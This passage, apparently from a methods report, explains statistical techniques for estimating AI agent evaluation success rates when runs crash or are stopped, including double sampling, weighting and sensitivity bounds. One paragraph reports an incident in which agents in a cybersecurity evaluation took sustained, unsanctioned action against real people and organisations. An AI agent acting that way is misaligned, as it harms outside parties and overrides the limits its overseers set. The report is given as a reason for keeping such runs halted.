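Doubly robust estimators offer some protection by adding a second model, which predicts the outcome. Let *m*(*V*) be the predicted chance that a run with history *V* succeeds. As before, π(*V*) is its chance of finishing, *C* is 1 if it finishes, and *Y* is 1 if it succeeds. The estimate is the average over all runs started of

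*m*(*V*) + *C* × (*Y* − *m*(*V*)) / π(*V*).

The first term is a prediction for every run, including those that crashed. The second term corrects these predictions using the finished runs, giving extra weight to those of a kind that often crashes.

In the thousand-run example, suppose the dropout model wrongly gives every run a 0.7 chance of finishing, but the outcome model correctly predicts 70 percent success for on-track runs and 20 percent for stuck ones. The predictions average 50 percent. Because they are right on average within each group, the corrections cancel and the estimate stays at 50 percent.

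Now suppose the outcome model is wrong and predicts 58.6 percent for every run, while the dropout model is right. The corrections are

(378 − 540 × 0.586) / 0.9 + (32 − 160 × 0.586) / 0.4 ≈ −86 successes.

Spread over 1,000 runs, that lowers the estimate by 8.6 points, to 50 percent. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 58.6 percent.

This protects against a badly chosen formula, but not against causes of crashing that are missing from the log, since both models use the same history. It also doesn't solve a failure of positivity. If every stuck run crashes, the outcome model has no finished stuck runs to learn from, so its predictions for stuck runs are guesses.

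*A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) compares four doubly robust estimators of treatment effects. One that fits the outcome model with the weights and then averages the model's predictions did particularly well in simulations. For agents, this means fitting a success model to the finished runs, weighted for dropout, and averaging its predictions over every run that started. The classifiers in *EarlyEval* may be a good starting point for the success model, because they already predict success from partial transcripts.

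Coulombe and Yang extend the idea to two sources of bias: who gets treated and when visits happen. Their estimator has a pair of models for each source, a weight model and an outcome model, and it works if at least one model in each pair is right. Evaluators usually don't need the treatment pair, because they choose which agent attempts which task. If an agent checks its own score and sometimes crashes, they would instead need one pair for the checks and another for dropout.

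Coulombe and Yang also tried their estimator on a survey of American adolescents, estimating how counseling affects the number of drinks they have per occasion. The survey had the outcome for everyone, so Coulombe and Yang deleted some answers using a rule they had made up and compared the results with the full-data effect of 0.35. An estimator that used only weights gave 0.36 when its visit model was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. Coulombe and Yang's estimator gave 0.40 with the right visit model and 0.39 with the wrong one, but its 95 percent intervals were wide (−1.36 to 2.53 and −0.13 to 1.34, respectively), so the close agreement may be partly luck.

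Evaluators could run the same kind of test on a benchmark. They would start with runs that all finished, delete some using a rule based on the log, such as dropping most runs with many recent errors, and check whether the weighted estimate recovers the average over all the runs. Repeating this with many random deletions would show how much the estimates vary and whether the dropout model and the cap on the weights suit that benchmark.

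## Continuing halted runs, and bounding what remains unknown

Evaluators can test the dropout model by deleting outcomes from finished runs and trying to recover them. But they base the deletion rule on the log, so the test can't show whether real crashes also depend on something outside it.

In the example of 1,000 runs on one task, 60 on-track runs and 240 stuck runs crashed. The weighted estimate of 50 percent assumes that the crashed stuck runs would have succeeded 20 percent of the time, as the finished stuck runs did. Suppose they would have succeeded only 5 percent of the time, perhaps because an unlogged memory leak ended the runs and would also have broken the final tests. Then 12 of the 240 would have succeeded instead of 48, and the true success rate is 46.4 percent. The log contains no outcomes for crashed runs, so it is identical in both cases, and any test that uses only the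 log must give the same result whether or not the outcomes are missing at random.

An evaluator with a saved copy of the files and transcript can often restore a halted run and let it continue. Clinical researchers can sometimes phone a patient who has left a study, but they can't resume the study from the day the patient left.

### Following up a sample

Continuing every halted run may cost too much, but continuing a random sample is enough. This approach is called double sampling, and Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin described its statistics for survival studies in 2001. Researchers draw a random sample of dropouts, make a special effort to learn what happened to them, and let each one represent several others.

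*Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* describes an HIV program in western Kenya that did this to improve its estimates of how many dropouts had died. The program had collected information on how to find patients as part of their standard care, before anyone knew who would drop out. Similarly, a harness has to save copies of its runs before anyone knows which ones will crash.

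The weights are simple. In lecture slides from UCSF, the University of California, San Francisco, people with known outcomes have a sampling fraction of 1, and dropouts have a fraction equal to the number followed up divided by the number of dropouts. Suppose an evaluator continues a random 100 of the 300 crashed runs. About 20 of them were on track, and 14 of those succeed. The other 80 were stuck, and 4 succeed. Each continued run counts three times:

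(378 + 32 + 3 × 18) / 1,000 = 46.4 percent.

This calculation needs no dropout model. Following up 100 runs instead of all 300 adds a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

The follow-up also lets the evaluator test the assumption that outcomes were missing at random given the run's status, which was impossible from the log alone. Among the stuck runs, 5 percent of the continued ones succeeded, compared with 20 percent of those that finished the first time. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 0.2 percent of the time, so the evaluator can reject the assumption.

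*Double Sampling for Informatively Missing Data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for the follow-up. Given the recorded history, selection must be independent of the outcome, and every kind of dropout must have some chance of selection. A random draw satisfies both, as long as the researchers obtain an outcome for everyone they select. Neither condition restricts why people dropped out.

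One option is to test whether outcomes are missing at random and, if the data pass, use a more precise method that assumes they are. Levis and colleagues tried this in simulations based on 5,693 patients who had weight-loss surgery. About 80 percent of the simulated patients had no recorded outcome, and the researchers followed up about 11 percent of those. The table shows how often 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true difference between two operations.

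| Analysis of the follow-up data | Missing at random | Moderate violation | Large violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never assumes missingness at random | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Always assumes it | 95.4% | 81.8% | 45.3% |
| Tests it, then chooses | 93.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |

Assuming missingness at random halved the variance when the assumption was true. But the test of that assumption often missed violations, and the intervals did not account for uncertainty in choosing whether to make it. An evaluator who has follow-up data should therefore usually analyze them without the assumption.

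The log is still useful. Robins, Rotnitzky and Bonetti (2001), in *Discussion of the Frangakis and Rubin Article*, objected that Frangakis and Rubin used "severely impoverished" data, which left out when patients dropped out and how their health had changed, though American clinical studies often record both. An evaluator can use the log to continue some kinds of run at a higher rate than others, as long as they weight each continued run by the inverse of its rate. A doubly robust estimator can also use the log. Because the evaluator knows the selection rates, a poor success model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

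### What can spoil a continuation

A continuation is informative only if it starts from the state in which the run stopped. A crash may destroy unsaved data and running programs but leave the transcript intact. The evaluator then has to resume from an earlier checkpoint, which can reintroduce some of the bias from restarting runs. If a run was on track at the last checkpoint, then got stuck and crashed, the continuation starts on track again and may never get stuck. Frequent checkpoints reduce this problem.

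The continuation also has to use the same model. A provider may update or retire the model after the crash, or may not return the hidden reasoning that was part of its context. Continuing runs within hours instead of months avoids most such changes. A run that exceeded its memory limit may crash again unless it gets more memory. As Anthropic's infrastructure experiment suggested, extra memory can make new approaches possible, so the evaluator has to decide how much to allow when defining the estimand.

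Some runs should not continue. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The agents had open internet access, and UK AISI had disabled some safety filters. An evaluator who halts a run for such behavior shouldn't restore it under the same conditions to fill a gap in the data. Continuing it in a sealed copy of the environment may be safe, but this changes the agent's task.

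If an evaluator can't restore some of the selected runs, replacing them with easier ones would reintroduce selection. Suppose 10 of the 100 selected runs are unrecoverable and 16 of the other 90 succeed. Counting the 10 as failures gives an overall success rate of 45.8 percent, and counting them as successes gives 48.8 percent. This range is 3 percentage points wide, compared with 30 without any follow-up.

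### What happened when stopped runs continued

Continuing a sample of runs also works when they hit a fixed limit, where dropout weights are useless. Raghu and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, where a 7-step limit had stopped 458 of 2,000 runs. They sampled 100 of the stopped runs, continued each one up to ten times with the same harness, and kept the 87 that had at least five usable continuations.

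On average, the continuations succeeded 24 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 15 to 33 percent. About 68 percent of the 87 continued runs never succeeded in any continuation, while 23 percent succeeded more than half the time. If these runs are typical of all 458 stopped runs, counting every stopped run as a failure understates the agent's eventual success rate by about 5.5 percentage points.

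The average would be 21 percent if the 13 runs excluded from the sample could never have succeeded, and 34 percent if they would always have succeeded. Raghu and colleagues also left out continuations that had not reached an outcome, so the follow-up was itself a completed-runs analysis. Their main interest was the score for the agent's stated confidence. Using the continuations instead of counting every stopped run as a failure lowered that score by 0.105. The drop was 0.101 when they counted unresolved continuations as failures and 0.158 when they counted them as successes, so the direction of the correction was not in doubt.

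Ten continuations per run were useful for scoring confidence, which requires a probability for each run. To estimate an overall success rate, it is better to continue more runs once each. With *n* runs and *M* continuations of each, the variance of the estimated rate is roughly

[Var(*q*) + E(*q*(1 − *q*)) / *M*] / *n*,

where *q* is a run's chance of success after the stop. Extra continuations reduce only the second term, and here most of the variation was between runs. Continuing all 458 stopped runs once would have taken fewer than half as many continuations and given a standard error of about 2 points instead of 4.5.

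When only some runs can be restored exactly, Raghu and colleagues recommend continuing those and training a model on their results to predict the results of the rest. The model has to be separate from the confidence measure being evaluated, so that the measure isn't graded against its own predictions.

### Evidence from larger budgets

Other evaluators have given agents large budgets from the start and then calculated how many runs would have succeeded under smaller ones. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calls this the most credible way to compare budgets, because the success rates being compared come from the same runs. The method assumes that a lower limit would not have changed the agent's behavior.

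McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table compares the upper end of each benchmark's usual budget with the budget they allowed.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
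| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. The gain on FrontierMath came from only 12 tasks and varied greatly between models.

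These gains also depend on an unusual scoring rule. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and McFadyen and colleagues counted the best one. In half of the runs, the agent learned after each submission whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The gain could be smaller on a benchmark that accepts only one final submission, since a larger budget would not allow more guesses.

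Larger token budgets have substantially improved agents' results on cybersecurity tasks. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8 percent of its tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80 percent time horizon on such tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

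But many halted runs would fail no matter how long they ran. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested an anonymous "Model E" on Cybench, a set of security challenges. The model reached its token limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* found that more spending raised success on Cybench but did not meaningfully improve it on BOTS v1, which tests how well agents investigate cyberattacks. The agents often used the extra budget for more searches after they had missed the key evidence.

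Results from one benchmark are therefore a poor guide to another. To learn what the halted runs would have done, an evaluator has to continue some of them on the benchmark in question.

### Stopping runs at random

Evaluators can plan for this by deciding at random which runs may continue, which gives them exact weights, as in PROBE.

UK AISI lists how to estimate high-budget performance from runs with smaller token budgets as an open question. Random stopping is one way to do this. Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs reach 10 million tokens without succeeding. The evaluator continues a random 40 of them to 50 million, and 6 succeed. Each success counts ten times, which adds 6 percentage points to the success rate, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. The continuations use at most 1.6 billion extra tokens, compared with 16 billion for continuing all 400.

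*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) uses random stopping to study how many responses a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. For some prompts this number is too large to reach in any practical experiment, so the method predicts a lower bound for each prompt, with the goal that the bounds hold for 90 percent of prompts.

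Checking a bound of 400 responses can take 400 responses. To save computation, Davidov and colleagues use the same design as PROBE, testing prompt *i* up to its predicted bound only with a known probability πᵢ. If there are *n* prompts, the estimated share of bounds that fail is

(1/*n*) Σ (1/πᵢ) × [1 if they tested prompt *i* and it produced an unsafe response before its bound, otherwise 0].

Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities that minimize the average weight within a fixed total budget. This makes πᵢ inversely proportional to the square root of the bound, up to a maximum of 1, so a prompt with a bound of 400 gets half the chance of one with a bound of 100. They also cap the bounds to prevent extreme weights. With an average budget of 10 responses per prompt and a cap of 100, no weight can exceed 10.

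The test used about 100,000 sentence openings, which a small Llama model completed about 30 million times in all. Close to 90 percent of the bounds held at every budget. A simpler design, which drew budgets at random without considering the prompt, gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small. An automatic classifier decided which responses were toxic, so its mistakes affect the results. The 90 percent guarantee applies on average across prompts and can fail for a particular group of them.

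Davidov and colleagues can set a prompt's budget using the prompt but not the responses, because their weights depend only on the prompt. An agent harness can also use a run's progress if it makes a new random decision at each checkpoint and records the probability. Suppose the server in the 1,000-run example is reliable, and the evaluator halts runs to save money. After an hour, all 600 on-track runs continue, but each stuck run continues with probability ¼. About 100 stuck runs remain and 20 of them succeed, with each success counted four times. Adding the 420 successes from on-track runs gives an estimate of (420 + 80) / 1,000, or 50 percent. This saves three quarters of the computation that stuck runs would have used after the first hour, but raises the standard error from about 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points.

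### Worst-case bounds

When continuing runs is impossible, the safest option is to report the lowest and highest success rates that the missing outcomes allow. In the 1,000-run example, the rate is 41 percent if every crashed run would have failed and 71 percent if every one would have succeeded. These bounds require no assumption about why the runs crashed, and they contain the true rate of 46.4 percent. The gap between them equals the share of runs with missing outcomes, so they are useful when that share is 1 percent but nearly useless at 30 percent, as in this example.

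Comparisons between agents are harder to bound. If two agents each lose 5 percent of their runs, the worst-case range for the difference between them is 10 percentage points wide, because one agent's missing runs might all succeed while the other's all fail.

Extreme assumptions can change a study's conclusion. *Early analgesic response to interventional pain procedures in hospitalized patients* compared survival between cancer patients whose pain responded to treatment and those whose pain did not. Treating patients lost to follow-up as ordinary censored cases gave a *p*-value of 0.13. Assuming that they all survived the year gave 0.21, and assuming that they all died on the day of last contact gave 0.026, the only one of the three results below the usual threshold of 0.05.

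Under the mild assumption that crashed runs would have done no better than finished runs with the same history, the upper bound in the example falls from 71 percent to the weighted estimate of 50 percent. Anthropic observed that most of its memory-killed runs would probably have failed anyway, which supports an assumption of this kind, at least for memory crashes.

### Tilting the weights

Between missingness at random and the worst case lies a method that Daniel Scharfstein, Andrea Rotnitzky and James Robins proposed in 1999. It lets the chance of dropout depend on the unseen outcome by an amount that the analyst chooses. For a run with history *V* and outcome *Y*, the odds of crashing are

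*P*(crash | *V*, *Y*) / *P*(finish | *V*, *Y*) = exp[*h*(*V*) + α*Y*].

The function *h* describes how crashes depend on the log, and α describes how they depend on the outcome after accounting for the log. If α is zero, the outcomes are missing at random.

When *Y* is success or failure, e^α is the odds of success for crashed runs divided by the odds for finished runs with the same history. If 20 percent of the finished stuck runs succeeded, their odds were 1 to 4. Halving the odds (e^α = 1/2) gives 1 to 8, so about 11 percent of the crashed stuck runs would have succeeded. For on-track runs, halving the odds lowers the success rate from 70 to about 54 percent.

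Once the evaluator has chosen α, the data determine *h*. In the stuck group, 32 runs finished and succeeded, 128 finished and failed, and 240 crashed. If the factor is ½, then

e^*h* × (½ × 32 + 128) = 240,

which makes e^*h* equal to 1.67. A finished success now gets a weight of 1 + ½ × 1.67 = 1.83, and a finished failure gets 1 + 1.67 = 2.67. Under missingness at random, both had a weight of 2.5. The same calculation for on-track runs gives 1.09 and 1.17, and the estimated success rate becomes

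(378 × 1.09 + 32 × 1.83) / 1,000 = 46.9 percent, before rounding the weights.

The result is close to the true 46.4 percent partly by luck. In the example, crashed on-track runs did no worse than finished on-track runs, while crashed stuck runs had about one fifth the odds of success of finished stuck runs. A single factor of one half is wrong for both groups, but the errors nearly cancel. An evaluator can also use a different factor for each group.

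| Odds of success for crashed runs, relative to similar finished runs | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (all fail) | 41.0% |
| ¼ | 44.6% |
| ½ | 46.9% |
| 1 (missing at random) | 50.0% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 4 | 58.4% |
| Unlimited (all succeed) | 71.0% |

The evaluator can't tell from the data which row is right, so they have to justify a range. The best evidence is a follow-up of similar runs, on the same benchmark or one with the same kinds of crashes.

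Without a follow-up, the evaluator can use the logged variables to judge how much the odds of success might differ between crashed runs and similar finished ones. If the evaluator had ignored whether runs were stuck, the crashed runs' odds of success would have been about 0.3 times the finished runs' odds, even under missingness at random. If no unlogged cause is likely to matter more than being stuck, and crashed runs are unlikely to do better than similar finished ones, a range from 0.3 to 1 is defensible and gives success rates from 45.1 to 50 percent.

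Evaluators can also ask how strong the dependence must be to overturn a conclusion. If a second agent never crashes and succeeds 47 percent of the time, the first agent still ranks higher unless its crashed runs had at most about half the odds of success of similar finished runs. Readers can then judge whether such a large difference is plausible. The evaluator should choose the range of dependence to consider before seeing which ranking it produces.

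Scharfstein and Robins (2002), in *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring*, developed a related method for survival curves. It adjusts for measured causes of censoring and shows how the curve would change if censoring still depended on failure time. An evaluator could use it for completion-time curves when stuck runs crash more often even after adjusting for the logged variables.

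### Shadow variables

An extra measurement, called a shadow variable, can sometimes replace the guess about α. It predicts the outcome but is independent of dropout given the outcome and the history.

For example, suppose a second model rates each agent's plan as good or poor before the run begins, and the agent never sees the rating. The 400 stuck runs might divide as follows.

| Plan rating | Runs started | Finished and succeeded | Finished and failed |
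|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 122 | 24 | 32 |
| Poor | 278 | 8 | 96 |

Let *a* be the weight of a finished success and *b* the weight of a finished failure. If the rating is a valid shadow variable, the same two weights apply in both rows. The weighted finished runs must also add up to the number that started:

24*a* + 32*b* = 122

8*a* + 96*b* = 278.

The solution is *a* = 1.375 and *b* = 2.78. The 32 finished successes therefore represent 44 successes, including 12 among the crashed runs. Adding the 420 successes from on-track runs gives the correct overall rate of 46.4 percent.

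But the same table fits missingness at random. An evaluator who treats the rating as ordinary history would weight the good-plan runs by 122/56 and the poor-plan runs by 278/104, and estimate an overall rate of 49.4 percent. The choice between the two answers depends on whether the rating is related to crashing other than through the outcome. If good plans also use less memory, for instance, the rating is not a valid shadow variable. The evaluator can check that ratings predict success among finished runs, but can't check from the data whether they are related to crashing in some other way.

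*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses shadow variables in off-policy evaluation, which estimates one decision rule's performance from data collected under another. In the paper's simulations, subjects with higher rewards were more likely to drop out. With 1,000 subjects, ignoring dropout gave a bias of −0.61, and only 82 percent of the 95 percent intervals contained the true value. Weighting with the help of a shadow variable reduced the bias to about −0.02 and raised coverage to 94 percent. With 500 subjects, ignoring dropout gave almost the same bias but 90 percent coverage, because the intervals were wider.

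They also tested the method on 4,490 complete records of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They simulated dropout by deleting later data, using a rule that made dropout depend on the patient's next consciousness score, and used the previous score as the shadow variable. For a rule imitating the doctors' treatment decisions, the full data gave a value of 1.08. The estimate that ignored dropout was 0.50, and the weighted estimate was 0.99, though its interval ran from about 0 to 2.

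Wang and colleagues designed the dropout in both tests, so they knew the shadow variable was valid. In the original sepsis data, where the reasons for leaving intensive care were unknown, weighting changed the estimates by at most about 0.1, much less than their standard errors. This could mean that dropout mattered little, or that the previous consciousness score was a poor shadow variable.
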